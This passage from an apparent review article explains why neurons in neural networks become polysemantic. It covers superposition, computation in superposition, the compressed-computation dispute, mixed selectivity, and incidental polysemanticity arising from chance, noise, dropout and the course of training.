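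For on-off features, *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* proves that, with suitable directions, such a decoder finds the active ones with high probability as long as their expected number is at most of the order of m/log n. The proofs guarantee success for every possible combination only when at most about √m features are active. A layer can therefore store far more features than it has dimensions, provided that few are active at once and occasional failure is acceptable.

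### From shared directions to mixed neurons

These toy models show that training can produce shared directions, but they don't demonstrate polysemantic neurons in the strict sense, because their hidden layer has no activation function and can be rotated without changing the output.

Suppose that a layer with 30 dimensions stores 60 features as 30 opposite pairs. If the pairs lie along the axes, each coordinate responds to two features. After a random rotation, each coordinate responds to all 60, typically with a weight of about 0.18. In both cases, the feature directions must overlap because there are fewer dimensions than features, but the number of features that each coordinate mixes depends on the rotation.

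The exact solution of Scherlis and colleagues' model also leaves the neuron axes arbitrary. The model squares each neuron's input separately, but its output is the sum of those squares, which is the squared length of the hidden vector, and rotating the vector doesn't change its length.

The geometry does limit how few features each neuron could mix under the most favorable rotation. Scherlis and colleagues point out that when features form many small blocks, such as opposite pairs, some choice of axes makes each neuron mix only a few features. In their own model, all the features that share dimensions are in one large block, so many neurons mix many features whichever axes one picks. Toy models with a ReLU on each hidden neuron, which do have special axes, also develop mixed neurons, so superposition can at least produce polysemantic neurons.

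The earlier counting argument applies to any layer, but it doesn't determine how many neurons are mixed. A layer with 512 neurons that represents 600 features could give 424 of the features a neuron each and store the other 176 as opposite pairs on the remaining 88 neurons, which leaves 83% of the neurons with only one feature. (This requires neurons that can take negative values, which ReLU neurons can't.) If the rarest features are rare enough, the layer could store them in even fewer neurons. Or it could spread every feature over all 512 neurons, so that every neuron is mixed.

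Nobody knows how many features a real layer represents. Researchers built the toy models with more features than dimensions and a loss that rewards reconstructing every feature, whereas a layer in a language model only has to pass on what later layers can use.

As evidence for this account, Elhage and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons are more common in the later layers of InceptionV1, where features such as floppy ears are presumably rarer than the edges that early layers detect. Polysemantic neurons are also very common in the first MLP layer of language models, which may have to distinguish rare cases such as the word "die" in English, German and Dutch. Both observations fit the account, but Elhage and colleagues inferred rather than measured how rare these features are, and early and late layers differ in many other ways.

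Elhage and colleagues also make a more distinctive prediction, that mixture-of-experts models should have less superposition because they run only some blocks of their neurons on each input. If a network had to compute only its active neurons, it could split a shared neuron into one neuron per feature with almost no extra computation, and it would avoid the interference. Shi and colleagues looked for a direct test of this prediction and did not find one.

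## Neurons shared because of what they compute

In the toy models of the previous section, a layer only has to store feature values so that a later step can read them back. Most layers in a real network also have to compute new values from them. Storing a feature takes a direction in activation space, but computing a nonlinear function of it also takes a nonlinearity, and a layer has only one per neuron. So a layer can have enough dimensions to store all its features but too few neurons to compute the values the next layer needs.

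Some functions also require neurons that read several features, however many neurons the layer has. Suppose the next step has to compute the product of two quantities, x and y, from a weighted sum of the layer's activations. If every neuron reads either x or y but never both, that sum is always a function of x plus a function of y, which can't equal xy. Two neurons that each read both quantities are enough if one computes (x + y)² and the other computes (x − y)², because (x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy.

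### Absolute values on too few neurons

Elhage and colleagues trained a toy model to output the absolute value of each of its input features:

h = ReLU(W₁x)

y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b)

Each feature is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between −1 and 1. The loss is again the squared error weighted by importance. In the earlier reconstruction task, the model computed its output without the hidden ReLUs when possible. Here it needs them to compute the absolute value, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For x = −0.4, the two neurons output 0 and 0.4, which add up to 0.4.

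With three features and six neurons, the model learned exactly this solution, with one pair of neurons for each feature. Three dimensions would have been enough to store the three features, but the computation needs the other three as well.

Elhage and colleagues then gave the model 100 features and only 40 neurons, enough to serve 20 features separately. Each feature was 0.8 times as important as the one before it. When each feature was present in 30% of inputs or more, every neuron served a single feature. At 10%, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic. At 3%, a small number of highly polysemantic neurons served the less important features, and at 0.1% every neuron was highly polysemantic. Between these extremes, the neurons that served a single feature tended to serve the most important ones.

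Many neurons had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others. Their top examples alone would make them look clean.

Elhage and colleagues also worked out how some of the shared neurons function. Suppose one neuron handles positive values of x₁ and negative values of x₂. With input weights of 1 and −1 and output weights of 1 and 1, each feature would cause a false output for the other that is as large as its own. The trained model used lopsided weights instead, for example 2 and −½ for the inputs and ½ and 2 for the outputs:

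| Input | Activation | Contribution to output 1 | Contribution to output 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 | 2 | 1 (correct) | 4 (should be 0) |
| x₁ = 0, x₂ = −1 | 0.5 | 0.25 (should be 0) | 1 (correct) |

The first feature now interferes badly with the second, with little interference in return. Another neuron repairs this by responding to positive x₁ and pushing output 2 down, say by 5. The total for output 2 is then 4 − 5 = −1, which the output ReLU turns into zero. The repair fails only when both features are active, which is rare if they are sparse. For example, when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, output 2 gets 5 − 5 = 0 when it should be 1.

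So these neurons are polysemantic because of a shortage, but what the layer lacks is neurons to compute with.

### Spreading each AND over many neurons

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a network designed to share neurons much more heavily. Its inputs are m features, each on (1) or off (0), and it has to compute the logical AND of every pair, which is 1 if both features are on and 0 otherwise. A single neuron can compute the AND of x₁ and x₂ as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), but giving every pair its own neuron takes m(m − 1)/2 neurons, or 4,950 for 100 features.

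Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, with a weight of 1 for each connection and a constant of −1. The neuron fires when at least two features in its subset are on. To read the AND of two particular features, they average the activations of all the neurons connected to both.

For example, suppose three neurons are connected to both "French" and "recipe". The first is also connected to "poem", the second to "dialogue" and the third to "citation". The average of the three is the reading for "French recipe". For a French recipe, all three neurons give 1, so the average is 1. For a French news story, all three give 0. For a French poem, the first neuron gives 1 and the others give 0, so the average is 0.33 when it should be 0. With thirty such neurons, only one of them connected to "poem", this error would shrink to 0.03.

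The construction makes such overlaps rare. With d neurons, each connection exists with probability p = log²m/√d. On average, dp² = log⁴m neurons connect to both features in any given pair, and only a fraction p of those also connect to any given third feature. The error therefore falls roughly in proportion to 1/√d. Each neuron responds to every pair of features in its subset, so no neuron is dedicated to a single AND.

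For m input features, with a fixed number active at once and an error of at most ε, a width proportional to log⁸m/ε² is enough if each feature has its own coordinate. If the input features already overlap, the required width is about √m/ε², up to logarithmic factors. These formulas describe how width grows as m becomes very large, and the savings in neurons are smaller or absent at ordinary sizes. With base-2 logarithms and no constants, log⁸m is about 97 million for 1,000 features, while giving each pair of features its own neuron would take only 499,500. For a million features, Shi and colleagues put log⁸m at about 25 billion, compared with 500 billion pairs. A particular network might need far fewer neurons than the formulas give.

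Errors would build up over several such layers in a row, so Hänni and colleagues add layers in between to clean up the activations. They cite what they call weak evidence that real models do something similar. In a small version of GPT-2, slight changes to the activations barely affected the output, as they would if later layers corrected small errors.

They also prove that a linear readout can recover every pairwise AND without anyone choosing the subsets, if the layer is wide enough and has random, normally distributed weights. The readout gives a positive weight to neurons in which the two features' weights have the same sign, and a negative weight to the rest. So finding the AND of two features in a layer doesn't show that the network learned to compute it or uses it.

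The theory assumes sparse features that are either on or off. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that their way of looking at neural computation "could turn out to be thoroughly confused".

### Storing is cheaper than computing

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, compared the widths needed to store features and to compute them. The number of dimensions a layer needs to store m′ sparse on-off features grows only with log m′. Computing m′ features takes at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons. They also describe a network that does this with on the order of √m′ log m′ neurons, so the lower bound is nearly tight. A layer with n neurons can therefore compute only about n²/log n features, although n dimensions can store a number of features that is exponential in n.

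The lower bound comes from counting. Suppose a network architecture must be able to output a million different ANDs in any order, depending on its weights. There are 1,000,000! possible orders, so the weights must hold log₂(1,000,000!), or about 18.5 million bits. If the network has one n × n matrix with 8 bits per weight, then 8n² must be at least 18.5 million, so n must be at least about 1,500. Storage needs a much smaller n, some modest multiple of log₂(1,000,000), which is about 20.

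These results depend on strong assumptions. The features are on-off, the tasks are pairwise ANDs or rearrangements of the inputs, and the main construction allows only two active inputs at a time. The required width grows exponentially with the number of active inputs allowed. The bound on the number of neurons also assumes a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight.

The bound applies to an architecture that must be able to compute any list of ANDs, so a network for one particular list might need fewer neurons. This is partly why the bound doesn't contradict the smaller widths in Hänni and colleagues' work. Their network always computes the AND of every pair, so its weights don't have to specify which pairs to compute.

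In one part of Adler and Shavit's construction, each AND gets its own random set of neurons, and both of its inputs feed into that set. The sets overlap, so each neuron helps compute many ANDs. Adler and Shavit report that their later study with Dan Alistarh found the same arrangement in small networks trained by gradient descent.

### What training finds for the same task

A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained small networks, usually with 1,000 neurons, to compute the AND of every pair of 100 inputs, with three inputs on at a time. The networks learned to share neurons, but every neuron received every input, with a weight close to one of two values, typically 0.1 or −0.25, whereas most weights are zero in the construction that Hänni and colleagues proposed.

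For any two inputs, this divides the neurons into four groups. The table shows their activations with a constant of 0.05, ignoring the other inputs.

| Inputs that are on | Both weights 0.1 | Weights 0.1 and −0.25 | Weights −0.25 and 0.1 | Both weights −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

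Adding the two outer columns, subtracting the two middle ones and multiplying by 4 gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is the AND. The other inputs add noise, which the readout reduces by averaging over many neurons in each group. Newgas argues that this makes the dense solution more accurate than the sparse one when few inputs are on, because far more neurons contribute to each reading. With ten or more inputs on, the networks began to use cruder solutions, such as adding the two inputs and multiplying by 0.4.

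Newgas found no separate circuits even in networks with 4,950 neurons, one for every AND. A shortage of neurons can't explain the sharing there, since dedicated neurons could have solved the task perfectly. Weight decay may have favored the shared solution during training, because it penalizes a few large weights more than many small ones.

### The compressed-computation dispute

Three studies of one small network show how hard it is to establish why neurons are shared, even when researchers know all the features.

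*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) trained 50 ReLU neurons to compute 100 functions, one for each of 100 sparse input features. The features took values between −1 and 1, and a fixed random matrix embedded them in a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions. The neurons read from the stream and added their results to it, and the transpose of the same matrix mapped the stream to the outputs. The target for each feature was x + ReLU(x). The stream already carried x, so the neurons seemed to need to add only ReLU(x).

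One neuron can do that for one feature, so 50 neurons can handle 50 features perfectly and ignore the rest. The average squared error is 1/6 for an ignored feature when it is active, and 0.083 across all 100 features. The trained network did better than this baseline, which suggested that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. Braun and colleagues suspected that the solution depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should, so they called it "compressed computation" instead.

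In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) traced the advantage to the residual stream. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03, so reading one feature from the stream also picks up a little of the other 99. The neurons could also lower the loss by correcting these errors. Bhagat and colleagues showed that the task is equivalent to training the neurons alone on ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M contains the overlaps with their signs reversed.

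When they set M to zero, the network no longer beat the baseline on sparse inputs. A network trained with M fell back to the baseline's loss as soon as they continued its training without M. The advantage also grew with the size of M, up to a point. These results are good evidence that the advantage came from the linear mixing term. The term doesn't fully explain the trained network's performance, because a solution they built by hand from M beat the baseline but did not match that network. Shi and colleagues add that each curve comes from a single training run.

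The neurons in the original network were still shared, and each feature used a combination of them. This sharing seems to have come largely from a side effect of the embedding. But anyone inspecting the neurons would have called them polysemantic, and might have concluded that the network was fitting 100 functions into 50 neurons.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection, so the target was just ReLU(x). Each feature was active in 2% of inputs. When they trained the network with squared error, its 50 neurons computed the function perfectly for half of the 100 features and ignored the others, as in the baseline. The network computed it about equally well for all 100 features when they trained on the fourth power of the error instead.

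The second network used a shared code. Each feature activated 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. The input weights clustered around 0.34 for the neurons in a feature's code and around −0.02 for the rest. To test whether the choice of neurons identifies a feature, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's activations to another feature's neurons. The strongest output was then always the other feature.

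The exponent matters because a shared code replaces a few large errors with many small ones. An active feature leaks slightly into the outputs of all the features that share its neurons. A hundred errors of 0.1 have the same total squared error as a single error of 1, but their fourth powers add up to only 0.01. Under the fourth-power loss, handling only half of the features gave a loss about 28 times that of the trained network. The trained network's outputs for active features were still too small, at about 81% of their correct values, because shrinking the outputs limited the leaks.

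The architecture, width and data were the same in both cases, so changing the loss function alone can change whether neurons are shared. Like the fourth power, every other exponent above 2 that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried, from 2.5 to 8, spread the error evenly across the features, with little variation between random seeds.

Models trained with squared error can still share neurons, as the absolute-value model and the reconstruction models did. One likely reason is that those models end in a ReLU with adjustable constants, which can remove small leaks. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network has a linear output, so even small leaks add to its error. The models also differ in other ways, and only a direct comparison could show whether this difference is the cause.

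The standard loss for language models differs from both of these, and it favored sharing in the earlier example with features A, B, C and D. Training the 50-neuron network on a version of the task with that loss would be useful. The closest experiment so far is in Gibson's *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* (2026), where a small ReLU network picks out a few tokens from a large vocabulary. That network also learned to give each token a sparse binary code across shared neurons.

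### Mixed selectivity

Neuroscientists say that a neuron has mixed selectivity if it responds to a combination of the variables in a task. In their account, a brain area mixes variables because this makes it easier for later neurons to compute many different functions with a simple weighted sum, not because it saves neurons.

Suppose two neurons carry two on-off variables, a and b, and a later neuron should respond when exactly one of them is on. No weighted sum with a threshold can do this. If a alone and b alone each push the sum above the threshold, both together push it higher still, unless the sum was already above the threshold with neither. A third neuron with the activation ReLU(a + b − 0.5) solves the problem:

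| a | b | Mixed neuron | 3a + 3b − 4 × mixed neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

With two neurons, the four conditions lie in a plane, and a linear readout can make 14 of the 16 possible yes-or-no divisions. Adding the mixed neuron spreads the conditions across three dimensions, which lets the readout make all 16. The mixing has to be nonlinear, because a neuron that computed a + b would add no new dimension.

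Rigotti and colleagues (2013) made this argument using recordings from the prefrontal cortex, as Shi and colleagues' review describes. The responses reached the maximum number of dimensions the task conditions allowed, but only after the researchers enlarged the recorded population by resampling. A simulated population with matched noise, in which each neuron responded to a single variable, stayed below that maximum.

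Mixing can also make the original variables harder to recover, a drawback that Orhan and Ma (2015) studied. Suppose one neuron responds with 0.7a + 0.3b and another with 0.3a + 0.7b, and each has independent noise with a variance of 1. To recover a, a linear readout has to take 1.75 times the first response minus 0.75 times the second. The noise in the result has a variance of 1.75² + 0.75², or about 3.6, compared with 1 for a neuron that responds only to a.

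Orhan and Ma found a loss of this kind in a model in which each neuron's response is a weighted average of its responses to two stimuli, with nonnegative weights. In their numerical comparisons, mixing reduced accuracy more than cutting the strength of the neurons' responses in half did. They suggest that mixing may suit tasks that need a function of the stimuli rather than the stimuli themselves. This fits the findings of Rigotti and colleagues, since sorting combinations into groups is a different task from recovering each variable.

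Mixed selectivity is useful because it adds dimensions, not because it saves space. In the example above, three neurons carry two variables. Mixed selectivity also doesn't require sparsity, since every variable in these neuroscience models has a value on every trial. Extra neurons might not reduce the mixing, because the network could use them to represent more combinations of variables.

Mixed selectivity also predicts that features sharing a neuron will be ones that a later layer needs to use together, such as the language of a text and its topic. This account is less convincing for the neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts, because it is hard to see why an image classifier would need a function of both.

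## Chance and noise during training

A network may also come to represent cats and cars with the same neuron without gaining anything from it. Training starts from random weights, so some neuron will respond slightly more to cats than the others do, and training tends to amplify that response. If the same neuron also happens to respond most to cars, training may amplify both responses. *Incidental polysemanticity* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2023) named this effect and demonstrated it in a toy model with enough neurons for every feature. The effect is called incidental because it comes from the starting weights and the course of training, and the task doesn't require it.

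### How one neuron wins a feature

The model is a tied autoencoder like the compression model of Elhage and colleagues. It computes x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx), where the column wᵢ of W holds the weights between feature i and the m neurons. It has no constants, and every training input contains exactly one of the n features, with a value of 1. The main change is an L1 penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the absolute activations to the loss. When only feature i is present, the activations are wᵢ itself, so the total loss is

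L = Σᵢ [(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩)² + λ‖wᵢ‖₁]

where ‖wᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Leaving out constant factors, gradient descent changes each feature's weights according to

dwᵢ/dt = (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)wᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩)wⱼ − λ sign(wᵢ)

Lecomte and colleagues describe the three terms as forces:

- Benefit, (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)wᵢ, lengthens the feature's direction until its length is 1.
- Interference, the sum over the other features, pushes the direction away from any direction that overlaps with it positively.
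- Regularization, −λ sign(wᵢ), moves every nonzero weight toward zero at the same speed.

Benefit is proportional to the size of a weight, while regularization is the same for all weights. Ignoring interference, a weight therefore grows only if its absolute value is above a threshold:

θ = λ / (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)

Suppose a feature has weights (0.6, 0.5, 0.3) on three neurons and λ is 0.12. The squared length is 0.70, so the threshold is 0.12/(1 − 0.70) = 0.4. The weights change at rates of 0.06, 0.03 and −0.03, which would take them to (0.66, 0.53, 0.27) after one unit of time. The squared length is then 0.79, which raises the threshold to 0.57, so the middle weight starts to shrink too. Eventually only the first weight is left, and it settles at about 0.93, where benefit and regularization cancel.

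The same thing happens with many neurons. Lecomte and colleagues estimate that the number of neurons a feature uses falls roughly as 1/(λt)², where t is the training time, and reaches one when t is about 1/λ. Their derivation leaves out interference, and they have no full theory of how the three forces act together.

### Two features on the same neuron

When a network has at least as many neurons as features, interference between features is weak early in training. It becomes important once two features have each settled on a few neurons and share one neuron.

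If cats have a weight of 1 on that neuron and cars have a weight of −1, they form an opposite pair like those in the compression models, and the output ReLU removes the false readings. The loss is the same as if each feature had its own neuron, so training does not push them onto separate neurons. Lecomte and colleagues call this a benign collision.

In a malign collision, both weights have the same sign, so each feature causes a false reading for the other. Interference shrinks both weights, and at least one quickly falls to zero. A feature whose weight reaches zero has to be represented by a different neuron.

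These rules give an estimate of how many polysemantic neurons to expect. Any two features have a 1/m chance of starting with their largest weight on the same neuron. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so there should be about n²/(2m) collisions. In half of them the signs are opposite, which leaves about n²/(4m) shared neurons. For 100 features, that is about 25 shared neurons in a layer of 100 neurons and 2.5 in a layer of 1,000.

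Lecomte and colleagues tested this with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The formula predicts 64 polysemantic neurons for the smallest network and 4 for the largest. The measured counts followed this trend, and the factor of 1/4 was fairly accurate.

This agreement is a little surprising for the narrowest layers, because the formula counts pairs, so three features on one neuron count as three collisions. With 100 features and 100 neurons, only about 15 neurons would be the first choice of both a feature with a positive weight and one with a negative weight. Features that lose a malign collision may account for the rest by forming new pairs on other neurons.

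The formula also implies that adding neurons is a poor way to prevent chance collisions. A network with as many neurons as features no longer has a shortage of neurons, but chance collisions become rare only when the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features. With 10,000 features, a network would need 25 million neurons to bring the expected number of shared neurons down to one.

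### Objections to the toy model

A reader of *Incidental polysemanticity* objected that the result probably depends on the training data, in which no two features occur together. They predicted that the polysemanticity would mostly or entirely disappear if features occurred independently and often enough. The authors replied that their assumption is fairly realistic, since most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together, but agreed that someone should test it.

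The objection is correct that sharing a neuron then raises the loss, because an opposite pair fails when both features are present. But training might not separate a pair that has already formed. Giving the car feature a small weight δ on an unused neuron improves its reading by only about δ², while the L1 penalty on that weight is λδ. With λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the penalty is ten times the improvement. The pair could therefore remain even though separate neurons would give a lower loss.

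Frequent co-occurrence could also mix features in a different way. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) analyzes sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild activations from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. According to its theory, an entry mixes features that are often active together, even if they are uncorrelated. For example, two independent features each present in 70% of inputs occur together in 49% of them. Making features co-occur in the toy model might therefore replace some opposite pairs with merged features.

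The same reader asked why the model needs the L1 penalty, since benign collisions don't increase the loss without it. Lecomte and colleagues answered that without the penalty the hidden layer could be rotated freely, so it would make little sense to ask which features share a neuron. The penalty makes the neuron axes special, much as the Adam optimizer seems to do in the residual stream.

This answer explains the design but limits how far the result applies to modern networks. The paper acknowledges that L1 penalties on activations are uncommon and are not the main reason modern networks have special axes. It suggests looking for similar winner-take-all dynamics caused by activation functions or normalization layers.

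Another obstacle is that the toy model's hidden neurons have no activation function, so they can represent two features with opposite signs. A ReLU neuron's activation can't be negative, so it can't represent cats with a positive activation and cars with a negative one. Lecomte and colleagues propose that two features could share a ReLU neuron harmlessly if they never appeared in the same context and later layers used the context to tell them apart. The cat and car neuron, which responds positively to both, would need an explanation of this kind.

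### Noise that favors single neurons

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) reports that noise in the neurons can also cause incidental polysemanticity. This happens only if the noise pulls each feature onto a single neuron, as the L1 penalty did. Whether it does depends on the shape of the noise distribution.

Suppose that every neuron receives independent noise with a variance of 1, and that a feature's direction w has length 1. The noise in the feature's reading then also has a variance of 1, whether the feature uses one neuron or many. But if the noise in each neuron has kurtosis k, the noise in the reading has kurtosis

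3 + (k − 3) Σᵢ wᵢ⁴

where wᵢ is now the feature's weight on neuron i. The sum is 1 for a feature on one neuron and 1/2 for a feature spread equally over two. Spreading a feature out therefore brings the kurtosis of the noise in its reading closer to 3.

Kurtosis matters because the output ReLU can filter out small errors but not large ones. The table shows the average squared error for an absent feature when the output has a constant of −1.2.

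| Noise in each neuron | Kurtosis of the noise | Error with one neuron | Error with two neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or −1, equally likely | 1 | 0 | 0.011 |
| Gaussian | 3 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| 10 or −10 in 1% of cases, otherwise 0 | 100 | 0.39 | 0.35 |

With light-tailed noise, a feature does better on a single neuron, because noise of size 1 never exceeds the constant, while the noise from two neurons can combine to 1.41. Features therefore tend to move onto single neurons, and two features can end up on the same one by chance. Heavy-tailed noise pushes features to spread across neurons, which also produces neurons that mix features when many features spread out. Gaussian noise pushes features in neither direction, because its distribution is the same after any rotation.

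Gaussian noise can still affect neurons that have an activation function. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) trained a network with 10,000 ReLU neurons to reconstruct clean images from noisy ones. With more noise, fewer neurons were active for each image, though none became permanently inactive. The neurons learned negative biases and specialized, often responding to edges at particular places in the image.

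This happens because a ReLU outputs zero whenever a neuron's total is negative. If the total is zero before noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added, the average activation is 0.40. If the total is −2, the average is only 0.008. A neuron therefore passes on less noise if it stays well below zero until its own pattern appears. The researchers suggested that training with noise might remove polysemanticity, though edge detectors and sparse activity don't establish that each neuron represents one feature. Some kinds of noise seem to make neurons more specialized, so "noise" is too broad a category to count as one cause.

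### Dropout and redundant codes

Dropout is a form of noise that developers add deliberately. At each training step, it sets a random subset of a layer's activations to zero, which discourages the network from relying on any one neuron.

Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, argue that dropout discourages monosemantic neurons because a feature is less likely to be lost when several neurons carry it. If the dropout rate is 20%, a feature carried by one neuron is lost 20% of the time, while a feature carried by three is lost completely only 0.8% of the time. But if every feature had three neurons in a layer with as many neurons as features, each neuron would have to help carry about three features.

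They also estimate how much information survives several layers of dropout. A code without redundancy loses a fraction D of its information at every layer, so it keeps (1 − D)ᴺ after N layers. A code that corrects its errors at each layer keeps about 1 − D throughout. With 20% dropout and five layers, the first code keeps 33% of its information and the second keeps about 80%.

Marshall and Kirchner trained image autoencoders with different amounts of dropout and examined the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix, which measure how much the activations vary along different directions. With more dropout, the eigenvalues generally fell off faster, so the activations varied mostly along fewer directions, as they would in a redundant code. But rotating the layer's activations doesn't change the eigenvalues, so they can't show whether individual neurons became more mixed. A wide enough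 layer could also be redundant without any mixing if each feature had three neurons of its own.

If dropout does spread features over more neurons, it should leave room for fewer features. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) found that dropout reduced the number of features in small networks with 16 to 128 hidden neurons. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each network's activations and calculated an "effective" number of features from how evenly the activity was divided among the entries in the autoencoder's dictionary. For example, four equally active entries count as 4 features, but if one entry has 97% of the activity and the other three have 1% each, the four count as about 1.2.

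Dropout reduced this number by up to 50%, with smaller reductions in wider networks. Accuracy also fell. Bereska and colleagues propose that the redundant copies used up capacity, so the networks dropped less important features. They didn't separately measure how mixed the neurons were, so this remains an interpretation. If it is right, dropout can increase polysemanticity while reducing superposition, which wouldn't be expected if polysemanticity came only from a shortage of neurons.

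### One network, several solutions

*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) provides the clearest evidence that the course of training matters. The experiment used 512 features, each present in one out of 64 inputs, so about eight were present at a time. A fixed random matrix compressed the feature values into 64 numbers, and a network with 1,024 ReLU neurons and a linear output had to recover all 512 values from them. The network therefore had enough neurons to give each feature two of its own.

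To measure how mixed a neuron was, the researchers activated each feature alone and divided the neuron's strongest response by the sum of all its responses. They counted the neuron as monosemantic if the result was above 0.999. A neuron that responds with 0.9 to one feature and 0.1 to another scores 0.9, so it would not count as monosemantic.

Networks trained with different learning rates reached almost the same loss with very different neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the other four had nearly monosemantic neurons. At low rates, a large share of the neurons responded to most of the features. Jermyn and colleagues believe, though only weakly, that these were separate minima with no path of equal loss between them, because they would otherwise have expected the neurons to change more after the loss levelled off. When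 some features were much rarer than others, the number of monosemantic neurons kept rising after that point, but the researchers suspect that the networks were still learning the rarest features, which barely affect the loss.

The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative constants, and the polysemantic ones had small positive constants. A negative constant keeps a neuron inactive when interference makes its feature seem faintly present. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started all the constants near −1, so that no neuron was active, and let them shrink slowly toward zero until neurons began to respond and learn. They stopped the shrinking halfway through training. With this change, every learning rate led to a highly monosemantic network, and the loss was as low as before or slightly lower.

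About 65 polysemantic neurons remained in the network with 64 inputs, compared with 33 for 32 inputs and 130 for 128. Together, these neurons raised each output slightly in proportion to how strongly its feature seemed to be present. This correction is almost linear, and a linear map from 64 inputs needs only about 64 neurons. So the remaining polysemantic neurons weren't an accident, because they did something useful that didn't require separating the features.

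An L1 penalty on the activations, at its best strength, gave about as many monosemantic neurons as the negative constants did. This is compatible with Lecomte and colleagues' model, where polysemantic neurons appear under an L1 penalty, because without the penalty every neuron in that model would respond a little to every feature. The penalty removes most of this mixing and leaves a few pairs of features that share a neuron by chance.

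Jermyn and colleagues also varied the number of neurons. Starting with negative constants did not change the loss in layers of 16 to 128 neurons, raised it slightly in layers of 256 to 512, and lowered it slightly in wider ones. They took this as weak support for the view that networks mix features because they have too few neurons. Wider layers had more monosemantic neurons, but layers that started without negative constants had far fewer than layers of the same width that started with them. How far the network separated features therefore depended on the course of training as well as the number of neurons.

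In a harder task that required absolute values, the more monosemantic networks had lower losses. Negative starting constants weren't enough to produce these networks without a high learning rate or slower shrinking. Training can therefore leave a network with mixed neurons even when separate ones would give it a lower loss.

These experiments varied the learning rate and the starting constants, so they show dependence on the training path more directly than dependence on chance. The mixed neurons also seem to differ from those of Lecomte and colleagues, since they respond to most features instead of two. It is uncertain whether larger models could do without their mixed neurons with as little loss in performance. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review, cites one study in which reducing monosemanticity improved performance and another in which monosemanticity increased with a model's capacity.

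### Why sparsity can have opposite effects

In the compression models, sparser features led to more sharing of neurons. Elhage and colleagues' model with ten features and five ReLU neurons shows the same trend. When each feature was present in at least half of the inputs, each of the five neurons represented a single feature. Only three neurons did when each feature was present in 20% to 50% of inputs, two at 15%, and one at 12%.

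Jermyn and colleagues found the opposite. Their networks had the most monosemantic neurons when each feature was present in about 3% of inputs. As features became more common, the neurons became more polysemantic, and almost none were monosemantic when each feature was present in about a quarter of inputs. The networks also had fewer monosemantic neurons when features were much rarer than 3%, largely because the negative constants had shrunk away before the network had seen enough examples. Making the constants shrink more slowly restored many of these neurons.

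The two results concern different problems. The layer in the compression models has fewer neurons than features, and sparsity lets features share neurons with little interference. Jermyn and colleagues' layer has twice as many neurons as features, but its input is already compressed. The layer has to undo that compression, and sparsity makes this easier.

Two random directions in 64 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.125. With eight other features present, the interference in one feature's reading is about 0.2, while the feature ranges from 0 to 1. A neuron with a negative constant can ignore most of this interference and still detect its feature. In the trained networks, such neurons typically began to respond when their feature reached about 0.4. With 128 features present, the interference is about 0.8, so no threshold can reliably separate the feature from the interference. The network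 then does better with rough estimates that combine many neurons.

Sparsity alone therefore doesn't determine how many features each neuron responds to. Greater sparsity makes features more likely to share neurons when the layer has too few neurons for its features, but less likely to share them when a wide layer reads from a compressed input. An MLP layer in a transformer could be in either situation, since it reads from a residual stream that may hold many overlapping features, and nobody knows how many features its neurons have to represent.

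### Telling chance from shortage

If features share neurons by chance, training the same network from different random weights should make different pairs of features share a neuron. In Lecomte and colleagues' model, with 100 features and 1,000 neurons, about 2.5 of the 4,950 possible pairs should share a neuron. Two training runs would have a pair in common in only about one of every 800 comparisons.

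Even if different runs pair different features, a shortage of neurons could still be the cause. When all features are equally common and important, a shortage doesn't favor any pairing over another. The test is more informative with real data, where some features occur together much more often than others, so a shortage should favor the same pairs in every run.

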